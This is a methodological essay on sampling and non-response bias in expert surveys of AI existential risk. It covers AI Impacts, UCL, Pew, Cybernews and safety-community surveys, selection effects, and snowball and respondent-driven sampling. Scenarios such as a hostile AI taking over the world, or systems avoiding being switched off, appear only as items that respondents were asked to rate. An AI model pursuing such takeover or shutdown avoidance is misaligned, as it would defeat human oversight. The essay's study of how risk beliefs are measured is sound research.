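Nobody knows *q*. In 2023, *r* was 0.15 and *p* was about one half, so the respondents contribute about 7.5 percentage points to P. P is therefore about 7.5% if none of the non-respondents would have given 5% or more, and about 92.5% if all of them would have. The gap between these two values is always 1 − *r*, which here is 85 percentage points.

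This formula doesn't include the number of people invited, so 30 answers from 200 invitations leave the same range as 300,000 answers from two million. A bigger survey shrinks the 2-point margin, which was already small, but doesn't narrow the 85-point range.

| Share of non-respondents who would give 5% or more | Share of everyone invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% |
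| 75% | 71% |
| 100% | 92.5% |

Whatever the nonrespondents think, about 1,400 researchers gave 5% or more, so AI Impacts' reply to the claim that nobody in AI worries about extinction holds even in the top row. A claim about the typical AI author is much less secure, because it requires the 85% who didn't respond to have views fairly similar to those of the 15% who did.

The two ends of the range are implausible, because more than 15,000 researchers from all over the world would not all agree. But narrowing the range requires evidence about the people who did not respond, and that evidence is better for some of them than for others.

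### People who saw the questions and left

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined. He complained that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He thought that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

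This criticism contains two objections. One is about wording, and the other is that sceptics may decline to take part, as Dietterich did, leaving the survey to people who find its questions reasonable.

AI Impacts has good data on people who quit its survey partway through. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even if the missing people were always the least worried, the true median for extinction would be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is 5%, the same as the recorded median.

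Dietterich would not show up in those figures, because he apparently left without answering anything. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions did the same. That implies that some 3,270 researchers looked, and 490 of them left. Suppose that all 490 would have put the risk below 5%, and that the researchers who never looked think like the respondents. The share giving 5% or more then drops from 50% to just under 49%. People who read the questions and left in disgust cannot have distorted the result much, because there weren't enough of them. (Many probably left before they saw anything about extinction, which first comes up on the third page.)

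However, Dietterich told Scientific American that the questions were slanted "as in previous years", so he already knew the survey. A researcher who was annoyed by an earlier round can delete the email without opening it, and will not be among the 490. AI Impacts mentions a "tiny informal poll" suggesting that something like 10% of non-respondents might have declined for reasons related to their opinions, though it doubts that the figure is so high. If it were, and if all these people would have given less than 5%, the share would fall from 50% to about 46%.

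That would take the median below 5%, but one half is a slightly low starting point. The 45th percentile of the answers was 5%, so at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. Starting from 55%, the same assumption leaves that share just above one half, so the median does not fall below 5%.

In 2024 the team added a link through which people could say why they were declining. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they did not want to help the campaign to slow AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Dietterich's refusal suggests reasons of this kind. Twelve volunteers cannot support an estimate, and even the innocent reasons are hard to interpret, because a researcher who says she has no time might have found fifteen minutes if the subject worried her.

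The assumption Dietterich disliked in the question's wording does not seem to produce the headline number. Respondents who were asked to assume that machines outperform humans gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 5%. They also each answered one of three questions about extinction or severe disempowerment that did not include that assumption, and the medians were 5%, 5% and 10%. Half of the respondents had answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. His broader complaint is harder to test, because researchers cannot ask about extinction without bringing it up.

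### People who never looked

The other 15,200 or so researchers never looked at the questions, so the questions cannot have put them off. They could still differ from the respondents in some way that is correlated with their views.

In 2023 the team looked up public details about many non-respondents, such as their gender and where they had studied, and compared response rates. Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, but AI Impacts describes two exceptions. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of risk.

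A large gap in response rates can have little effect on a survey's results. Only about one AI author in ten is a woman. Suppose 40% of women and 52% of men would put the risk at 5% or more (these figures are invented, but the gap is fairly wide). The true share is then 50.8%. With women responding at 66% of the overall rate, the survey would show 51.2%. The error runs the other way for respondents who studied in Asia, because more responses from them would have raised the estimated risk.

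These checks only cover things that an outsider can look up. Two men who took the same degree at the same university may have opposite views on whether AI could kill everyone, and the one who thinks the idea is silly may be more likely to delete the invitation. Equal response rates across groups don't rule out this kind of bias.

AI Impacts also checked whether interest in the subject affected the answers. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" could not remember thinking about it or had discussed it a few times at most. Their median for extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, which puts a rough upper limit on the share from the AI safety community. Members of that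 community were probably keener to take part, and a few wrote in to make sure their colleagues had been invited, but the median would be the same without them.

This is the best evidence against the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. It is weaker evidence on whether dismissive people are missing. Among researchers who had hardly thought about the subject, those who answered an email about the future of AI may be more open to the idea of dramatic change than those who ignored it. The survey is also more credible as a description of the profession because it included people who had barely considered the question, but a forecaster would trust those people's answers least.

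Recognition of the organisers could also introduce bias, since an AI author who knows AI Impacts could guess what the survey will ask. In 2022 the team sent invitations with various combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford University and MIRI, and saw no systematic difference in response. This was not a careful experiment, because the team was also changing other parts of the email to get more replies, but a large effect would probably have been visible.

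Critics disagree about which way the survey is biased. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* claims that it overstates the danger, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, so a list of AI authors probably contains too many people who expect rapid progress, even before any invitations are sent. Both criticisms could be right, because some of the people who expect rapid progress are also the most frightened of AI.

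Together, the checks make the extreme rows of the table very hard to believe. A large share of AI authors, quite possibly half, would probably give 5% or more. The checks do not justify treating the result as accurate to within 2 points.

### Paying more to find out

Grace and colleagues could properly measure one bias in the same survey, the effect of question wording. They asked half of the respondents for the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive by certain fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Because the team had assigned the wordings at random, it could be confident that the wording caused the difference.

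A survey team can choose at random whom to press harder for a reply. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. Suppose the team picked 300 non-respondents at random, offered each of them $500, and 60% accepted. That would cost $90,000, which is close to what the team already spends. The views of the other 40% would remain unknown, so the worst-case range for all non-respondents would shrink from 100 points to 40, and the range for the whole sampling frame from 85 points to 34 (plus a few points of sampling error, since the sample is small). That range is still wide, but the team would learn far more this way than from another 2,000 ordinary respondents.

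### A lower response and a higher median

AI Impacts collected the answers for its 2024 round in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of advances in AI. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That must be a mistake, because the same page gives 2,778 respondents for 2023.

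The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and about 10% responded, down from 15%. On the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%. According to Portfolio, 51% of respondents across all three versions gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median answer doubled in a year. AI researchers may have become more worried, but much less than twice as worried. People tend to give round numbers, so the median tends to jump between them. If 49 people in a hundred say 10% or more and the other 51 say 5% or less, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 10%, the median doubles to 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already given at least 10%, depending on the question.

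The fall in the response rate also complicates the comparison. Suppose 40% of AI authors thought the risk was at least 10% in both years, and nobody changed their mind. If everyone was equally likely to respond in 2023, 40% of respondents would have given that answer. If worried authors responded at a rate of 12.75% in 2024 and the rest at about 8.2%, the overall response rate would have been 10%, and 51% of respondents would have put the risk at 10% or more. A modest difference in willingness to reply would therefore be enough to produce the new median.

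There is no evidence that this happened, and it is at least as plausible that the researchers changed their minds after another year of fast progress. Their forecasts for human-level AI also became earlier, moving from 2047 to 2042. Comparing the answers of people who responded in both years would help separate the two explanations, because that group consists of the same people each year.

The survey team thinks its invitation list probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the team takes names. More reminders can't fix this, since these researchers never receive an invitation.

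### Other lists, other questions

The UCL-led survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,000 respondents, roughly 50% more than AI Impacts had in 2023. AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, which implies about 100,000 invitations. The worst-case range is therefore 96 points, wider than for AI Impacts' survey despite the larger sample. Since 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Nobody would believe the upper figure, but a reader who rejects AI Impacts' results because only 15% answered has even more reason to reject these.

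AI Impacts also complains that the team behind the UCL-led survey chose whom to survey in a way that outsiders cannot follow, apparently threw out 20% of the completed questionnaires, and does not report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, since this is the only survey of AI researchers larger than its own, but these are fair questions about any survey.

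The UCL team's open question does at least meet Dietterich's complaint, because it asks what worries researchers without suggesting an answer.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey drew its 1,013 AI experts from 21 conferences and included only people in the United States. Using more conferences can bring in people whom a short list of elite technical venues would miss. The limit to one country suits Pew's purpose of comparing experts with the American public. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The result does not apply to AI authors worldwide. AI Impacts found that opinions differ with where people studied, and a US list will have a different mix of educational backgrounds from a worldwide one.

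A recent survey by the news site Cybernews is much smaller. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 103 researchers answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Respondents had to have published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes what appears to be the same survey but reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The two figures are compatible if enough people chose "stop", but a reader needs the full list of answer options to see that.

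With 103 respondents, the ordinary margin of error is nearly 10 points, so "more than half" may be less than half. But the number of people Cybernews invited matters most for interpreting the survey. If it invited 120 researchers, between 34% and 48% of them wanted to slow development, and the survey is a good guide to that group. If it invited 12,000, the same 103 answers would be consistent with anything from 0.3% to over 99%.

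Anyone who publishes a survey of AI authors should therefore disclose at least the following:

- where the names came from, how many people received an invitation, and how many messages bounced
- how the team checked that respondents met the eligibility rule, and how many it removed afterwards
- what the invitation said about the topic, who appeared as the sender, and what respondents were paid
- the exact wording of each question, with all the answer options and the number of people who answered it

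Readers need the last of these, though it may look fussy. Playtech reports that 5.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey think superintelligence already exists. Six people out of 103 would be 5.8%, while six out of 102 is 5.9%, so at least one respondent seems to have skipped that question. One missing answer is harmless, but if thirty people had skipped a survey's question about catastrophe, a reader with only the percentages might never find out.

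## Recruiting through safety organisations, forums and personal networks

A list of conference authors misses many of the people who study AI catastrophes professionally. Some work at small institutes and seldom send papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Others publish mainly on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where the AI safety community posts and debates essays. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) noted in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that most work on the newer ideas about how AI could destroy humanity's prospects had appeared only as blog posts, without the detail of a book or the rigour of peer review. McLean (2024) observed in *Big Picture AI Safety* that many opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices.

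Researchers usually recruit AI safety experts by writing to their employers, posting on forums or asking acquaintances for names. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, for instance, published *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* on the Alignment Forum partly to get advice from other people working on elicitation. These channels cost almost nothing, and response rates can be high because people often know whoever is asking. However, recruiting through a community tends to select people who are already influential in it.

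### Surveys of the safety community

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a two-question survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30% (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*).

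Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He relied on representatives to pass the survey on to everyone who researched long-term AI topics, or had done a lot of such work, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In effect, each representative applied the eligibility rule differently. OpenAI's representative posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, told people to answer only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many members did. FHI's deliberately included borderline cases, and CHAI's gave a headcount from memory. The figure of 117 and the 38% response rate are therefore approximate.

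Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their survey in August 2020 but published it about a week after Bensinger's. They invited 135 researchers from a dozen safety and governance organisations, along with some independent researchers, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was responsible. The scenarios ranged from a single hostile system taking over the world to a war that AI had made worse. The median estimate for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

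The respondents' median confidence in these numbers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die), even though Clarke and colleagues had told them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. In a reply on the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the team said readers should treat the results only as "signposts" to the scenarios people find most plausible.

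Both surveys are out of date, because the respondents answered before ChatGPT existed. A more recent survey covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The organisers surveyed them in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so respondents could also count pandemics and nuclear war. They also disagreed about what "disempowerment" covers. One put extinction itself below 10%, and another did not count a future as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

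| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger, first question | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Drastic loss of future value from too little technical safety research | 20% | About 30% |
| Bensinger, second question | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Drastic loss of future value from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 30% | About 40% |
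| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The two older surveys had much higher response rates than the big surveys of AI authors. In the worst case, the share of invited people who hold a given view is uncertain by 44 percentage points in Clarke and colleagues' survey, about 62 in Bensinger's, and 85 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. But these ranges cover only the people who were invited, and someone inside the community chose them.

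The two lists also gave different results. Clarke and colleagues counted war and misuse as well as systems that don't do what people intended, so their question should have produced the higher number. Their median was 10%, compared with 30% for Bensinger's second question. Bensinger and a member of the other team discussed the difference in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*. An obvious possible explanation was that more of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI, whose staff are known for their pessimism. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI (19%), compared with one of 43 in the other survey (2%), and those five gave a mean of 80% on his second question.

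MIRI cannot explain most of the gap, though. Without those five people, the mean on Bensinger's second question is about 35%. Putting MIRI back in at 2% of the total gives about 36%, which removes only 4 of the 17 points between the two means. (Seventeen respondents did not state an employer, and if several of them were from MIRI, the effect would be larger.)

Commenters offered other explanations. Bensinger's respondents might have known that he considered the risk high, which could have influenced them. The other team had respondents choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which might have made low answers look normal. One person who took the 2020 survey recalled being uneasy giving probabilities as high as 65%, for fear of making the community look weird. In a small field, where respondents care about its reputation, social pressure can lower answers as well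 as raise them.

Surveying a community is useful partly because insiders can misjudge it. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description most closely, 11 (58%) did.

### People who enter because they are worried

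Few people take a job preventing AI catastrophes if they think the danger is negligible, so recruiting from safety organisations would bias a sample towards concern even if everybody in the field reasoned well. McLean acknowledges this bias in a set of interviews with safety experts, all of whom at least partly accepted that AI is an existential risk.

Suppose 1,000 people study the arguments equally carefully, and 600 then put the risk at 1%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 50%. If 2% of the first group, 20% of the second and 50% of the third go to work on AI safety, that makes 12, 60 and 50 people, or 122 in all. The median estimate is 1% among all 1,000 but 10% among the 122, and the mean rises from 8.6% to 25.5%. A survey of the field would report the higher figures even if all 122 people responded.

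Members of the AI safety community can reply that they have studied the arguments longest. Someone who has worked on the problem for five years has heard most of the objections and knows which have good answers, while a machine-learning researcher who dismisses AI risk may never have encountered the arguments for taking it seriously.

A survey of 111 people with experience or publications in machine learning offers some support for this (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should begin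 by explaining such concepts.

The correlation between familiarity with AI safety and worry about AI risk could equally be due to worry leading people to study the subject. People who are already worried read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who think the worry is silly spend their time on other things. A survey of theologians on whether God exists would be biased in the same way, even though they have studied the arguments longer than almost anyone.

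Field's survey also provides very little evidence about safety researchers themselves. Most of those in the sample came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, with which Field was affiliated. The main comparison apparently included only seven of them, judging by the group's nine average scores, which are all multiples of one-seventh. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the seven averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. Such a large gap is probably real, but seven people, mostly from one programme, cannot show what safety researchers in general believe.

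Evidence about how people's views change after they join the field would be more useful. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said that, since their first year in the field, they had lowered their probability that a single hostile system would take over. So people in the field revise their opinions, and not always towards more alarm. But Clarke and colleagues caution that these respondents may have come to expect some other catastrophe first. The survey also could not include anyone who had studied the arguments, decided that they were weak and left for another career.

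A better test would be to ask newcomers for their estimates when they arrive and again two years later, including those who have left by then. Without such data, safety researchers' long study of the subject is a good reason to ask them which scenarios exist and how the arguments for them work, but a much weaker reason to accept their average probability, which their choice of career has probably raised by an unknown amount.

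### Seventeen interviews

The safety community also disagrees about who represents it. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts for FAR AI, a research non-profit, about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what mistakes the community had made. McLean made a "pseudo-random" selection, aiming for senior people who were easy to track down and had a variety of opinions and backgrounds.

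Nobody from MIRI took part. McLean approached several of its staff, but none was available. This mattered because many interviewees criticised MIRI, which had little chance to answer.

A LessWrong commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* objected that the vast majority of its 17 interviewees worked for leading AI companies, for Open Philanthropy, or for groups close to it or funded by it. The commenter believed that people in this cluster are generally more optimistic than those at organisations such as MIRI, Conjecture or the Future of Life Institute. The commenter also thought that technical researchers were over-represented, and that they tend to favour technical solutions over social ones.

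This complaint came from someone who knew the safety community well and thought the sample was too hopeful, whereas outsiders usually complain that surveys of the community exaggerate the danger. Both can be right, because respondents can be more worried than AI researchers in general but less worried than the rest of the safety community.

Another commenter doubted that a "representative sample" of the community meant anything definite. It could mean a random draw from everyone who has done any work on AI safety, a sample that gives more weight to influential people, or one that favours people whose judgement the researcher respects. The commenter suggested that researchers on projects like this one should choose whom they like and say so openly. Somebody else pointed out that McLean had already warned that the sample might not be representative.

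The damage depends on what the interviews are for. These were meant to map the range of opinion. They were not a good way to measure how common each opinion was, and McLean never claimed they were. For mapping the range, it hardly matters if one cluster supplies ten people instead of five, but it matters a great deal if a historically influential school of thought is missing. A researcher who notices such a gap can fill it with two or three more interviews.

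The critics of the Summit survey similarly objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, reading the same memos beforehand can make a group look more united than it is, so a researcher who recruits at a conference should at least send out the questions before any reading material.

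### How referrals drift

A snowball sample starts with a few people, called "seeds", who name others, who then name others in turn. Part of the MIT-led Delphi panel came from a sample of this kind. The method reaches people who are not on any list, but people tend to name like-minded colleagues, which changes the make-up of the sample over several rounds.

Imagine a field with two groups of equal size. Members of group A name other members of A 90% of the time. Members of group B are more outward-looking and name members of A 30% of the time. If *a* is A's share of one round, its share of the next round is

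0.9 × a + 0.3 × (1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6 × a

This equals *a* only when *a* is 0.75. In each round, the distance from 75% shrinks to 60% of what it was, so A's share ends up near 75% wherever it starts.

| Round | A's share if all seeds are from B | A's share if all seeds are from A |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 90% |
| 2 | 48% | 84% |
| 3 | 59% | 80% |
| 4 | 65% | 78% |
| 5 | 69% | 77% |

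If members of A put the risk at 30% on average and members of B at 6%, the true average for the field is 18%. The snowball sample's average settles at 24%, and more rounds of referrals don't correct it. Two researchers who started from opposite ends of the field would eventually get the same figure, and might well take their agreement as a sign that it was right.

In practice, most snowball samples stop after a round or two, so the choice of seeds matters a lot. In the example, A's share after one round is either 30% or 90%, depending on where the researcher started. Kirchherr and Charles (2018) examined 211 attempts to contact people through snowball sampling, which led to 81 interviews about movements against dams in Southeast Asia. They found evidence that using several separate seeds makes a sample more diverse. Starting with equal numbers from A and B would give 60% after one round,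 which is still wrong but much closer. This works only if the researcher already knows that A and B exist.

### Weighting people by their contacts

Public-health researchers had to deal with the same problem when they studied groups such as people who inject drugs, for whom no list exists. Their solution is respondent-driven sampling, a version of snowball sampling in which each participant also reports how many contacts they have in the group. As Berchenko (2013), in *Modeling and Analyzing Respondent-Driven Sampling as a Counting Process*, explains, well-connected people have more chances to enter the sample, so a plain average leans towards their views. The standard method assumes that a person's chance of entering is proportional to their number of contacts, and it weights each answer by the inverse of that number:

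estimated average = (sum of yᵢ / dᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1 / dᵢ)

Here *yᵢ* is person *i*'s answer and *dᵢ* is how many contacts they have. Someone with 30 contacts gets a third of the weight of someone with 10.

The correction can recover the true average exactly. Suppose each member of A in the example has 30 contacts and each member of B has ten. A snowball sample of 100 people then contains 75 from A and 25 from B. A's total weight is 75/30 = 2.5 and B's is 25/10 = 2.5, so the two groups count equally and the estimate is 18%, the true average.

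*The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) lists conditions for this estimator and warns that they are hard to meet in practice. Respondents must know how many contacts they have, and each must recruit exactly one other person. An AI safety researcher would struggle to count her contacts, since it is unclear whether to include someone she knows only from arguing on a forum. If she forwards the invitation to a group chat, she may also recruit more than one person, which would break the second condition.

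One-way relationships are also a problem for the method, and *Linked Ego Networks* (2012) identifies them as a possible source of large bias. For example, a doctoral student may name a famous professor who has never heard of the student. If members of B name members of A because A's members are famous, but everyone in both groups reports 20 contacts, all the weights are equal and the estimate stays at 24%.

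In a small field, the usual weights can also correct too much. When nearly everybody takes part, people with many contacts are only slightly more likely than others to be in the sample, but the formula still gives their answers less weight. If all the members of A and B answered, the plain average would be right at 18%, while the weighted average would be 12%. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) demonstrates this overcorrection and offers an estimator that allows for it, but the estimator requires the size of the population, and nobody knows how many people study AI risk.

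Even where estimates are about right on average, a single study can be far off. *Linked Ego Networks* cites simulations by Goel and Salganik in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. With that much variance, 100 respondents give an estimate about as precise as 10 to 20 people chosen at random would. The usual formulas for the margin of error can understate this variance. They assume that the group of the next person named depends only on the group of the person naming them, and not on who came earlier in the chain. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) tested this assumption on 215 networks of university and school students. It failed in every one, so the formulas made the results look more precise than they were.

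Asking respondents how many colleagues they know is still worthwhile and takes little effort. If weighting by their answers barely changes the average, well-connected people probably do not hold very different views from the rest. If the weighted and unweighted averages are far apart, the researcher knows that differences in how connected people are affect the result, but not which average to believe.

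### Keeping a record of the names

A researcher who cannot correct the bias can at least make the selection easy to inspect, for example by using *peer-esteem snowballing*. A few leading figures name the peers they most respect, and the people nominated repeatedly become the panel, according to *Snowball Sampling*, a guide by the market-research company TGM Research. *Peer Esteem Snowballing* (2009) describes the method as borrowed from research on hidden populations. It argues that the method can reach a sizeable part of a small expert population, but acknowledges that there is no robust measure of its reliability.

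If the researcher counts nominations and publishes the totals, outsiders can see how many people vouched for each panellist. Counting also helps to show when to stop, because a round that produces hardly any new names suggests that the search has covered most of the network. But it does not remove the drift, and a strict threshold makes the drift worse. Suppose groups A and B have 50 members each and everybody names five people, with the same habits as before. Members of A receive six nominations each on average and members of B four. If people choose at random within each group and the researcher admits only those with at least eight nominations, about 83% of the panel will come from A.

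Limiting nominations is a simpler safeguard. *Expert identification & selection protocol*, a written plan for assembling an expert group, lets each initial expert suggest up to three more. It also sets in advance the order in which researchers send invitations, and requires that at least a third of the invitees not be men. A similar quota could reserve places for different schools of thought about AI risk, although someone would have to decide which schools deserve them.

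Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024) documented their recruitment in useful detail in *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, a study led from the University of Melbourne. Disinformation, like AI risk, spans many professions, from psychology to journalism. The team built a list of 304 names from conference and institutional mailing lists, relevant publications and their own professional networks. They included their definition of an expert in the invitation, which they asked people to forward to colleagues but not to post on social media. Sixty-six people joined, and 42 of them completed the final survey.

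The team published counts by profession and country in its *Sampling and demographics appendix*, including fields that supplied only one person, such as chaplaincy and accounting, so readers can check its claims about the sample. Kruger and colleagues write that most of the sample was in Australia, but only 15 of the 42 people listed by country were. They also say that the sample "can be considered representative" because they recruited strategically across many fields, but they list as a limitation that it favours experts in established professional networks. The limitation is more convincing. Recruiting from many fields ensures variety, but the chaplain was on the panel because an invitation reached them, and nobody knows how many other chaplains work on disinformation.

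Forwarding also obscured the response rate. Dividing 66 by 304 gives 22%, but this is not a response rate, because some of the 66 may have heard of the study from a colleague and some colleagues may have ignored the message. The team could have kept the benefit of referrals by asking people to send back names and issuing the invitations itself. It would then have known who nominated whom, how many declined, and whether most of the panel traced back to the same few people.

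## Recruiting from AI companies, government and defence

Forums and personal networks mostly reach people who already discuss AI risk in public. An engineer at an AI company or an analyst at an intelligence agency may know more about parts of the problem but usually can't discuss them with strangers. Even large panels include few of these people. For example, the MIT-led Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had nine panellists from frontier AI companies and 12 from government.

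Company staff often use a model for months before the public does. They may know which safety tests it failed at first, what the company then changed, and how much time the safety team had before the launch. A government official may know that a regulator has a certain legal power but no staff who could use it. Intelligence analysts follow how hostile states behave, including what their hackers and armies are trying to do with AI. People who buy equipment for armed forces know how long a purchase takes, what testing the contract requires, and how often somebody waives it.

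Insiders' knowledge is mostly about the present, so it helps most with questions about the next year or two. An engineer who has already used a model due for release next spring has an advantage in predicting what attackers will do with AI next summer. Her advantage is much smaller on a question about 2050, because that model will be long obsolete by then.

### Why insiders don't answer

Many company employees need permission to take part in outside research, and this requirement can change who ends up in the sample. Suppose a researcher wants to survey 100 employees, 30 of whom are seriously worried about their employer's models. If half of the other 70 ask for permission and get it, but only a tenth of the worried ones do, the sample will have 35 unworried people and three worried ones. About 8% of the sample would be worried, compared with 30% of the employees the researcher wanted to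 survey. This can happen without the company censoring anybody, if worried employees don't ask because they expect an awkward conversation with their manager.

Classification is harder to get around, because even a probability estimate can reveal secret information. Suppose public sources suggest a 10% chance that a certain country will field a new autonomous weapon next year, and an intelligence analyst answers 80%. Anyone who knows where she works could guess that she has seen classified evidence. A careful analyst will either decline to answer or give an estimate based only on public sources. The second option adds an official to the survey's respondents without adding what she knows from her work.

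People in small groups are also easy to identify. About 26% of the MIT-led panel were women, and 36% of those whose region is known were in Europe. If the nine company panellists had the same make-up as the rest, we would expect about 9 × 0.26 × 0.36 of them, or slightly less than one, to be European women. Colleagues could therefore learn one person's opinion from a table that broke down answers by employer, region and gender. The usual protection is not to publish results for any group smaller than, say, five or ten people. Pooling the insiders with everybody else also protects them, but then their answers barely affect the result. For example, if nine people out of 227 say 50% and the rest say 10%, the average is 11.6%.

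Survey researchers have a method for questions that could get respondents into trouble, called randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and on tails they answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is honest, but the researcher can still work out the group's answer:

true share = 2 × (share who said "yes") − 1

If 65% of respondents say they have seen an unreleased model do something alarming, the estimate is that 30% really have. The coin toss makes the estimate much less precise, though. With 100 respondents, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 if everyone had answered directly, so the 100 answers give about the same precision as 23 direct ones. With nine respondents, the standard error is about 32 points and the estimate is useless. The method could work for a survey of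 a whole company, but not for the handful of company staff on a typical expert panel.

Former employees are easier to recruit because they no longer need a manager's permission, though they may still be bound by confidentiality agreements. Their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave, and some left because they disagreed with the company, so they are not a random sample of its staff.

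### A survey by intelligence researchers

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) tried to recruit from most of these groups at once for *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. All three were affiliated with the US government's National Intelligence University, so they could reach people in defence more easily than most researchers could. They published a journal version in *Futures* in August 2023.

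They wanted to map possible futures, not predict which would happen. Their technique, general morphological analysis, divides the future into dimensions and lists a few possible conditions for each. One dimension was how fast AI would improve, with conditions ranging from slow to fast. Another was who would develop it first. There were 14 dimensions and 47 conditions in all, and choosing one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations. Respondents rated how likely each condition was and how it would affect security and stability. The team averaged the ratings, combined the conditions in pairs, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four scenarios.

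To find participants, Kilian and colleagues compiled one list of active machine-learning researchers and another of universities and research groups with AI risk programmes, large technology companies with safety teams, and existential-risk institutes. They also looked for analysts who specialise in the risks of new technology, including people in defence and intelligence. These analysts mattered most for the impact questions, which required some knowledge of geopolitics and governance. The team also looked for participants through AI alignment forums and existential-risk conferences.

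The forum appeals survive and show what respondents saw. In *AI Alternative Futures*, posted on LessWrong on 27 April 2022, Kilian introduced himself as a graduate student and asked for help because he was running out of time to collect data. He had split a long survey into two anonymous short ones, each taking less than five minutes, and said people could skip any question. A second appeal, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum with a link to a revised survey. Kilian also left a survey link in the comments on another person's post and asked readers to help if they had a free minute.

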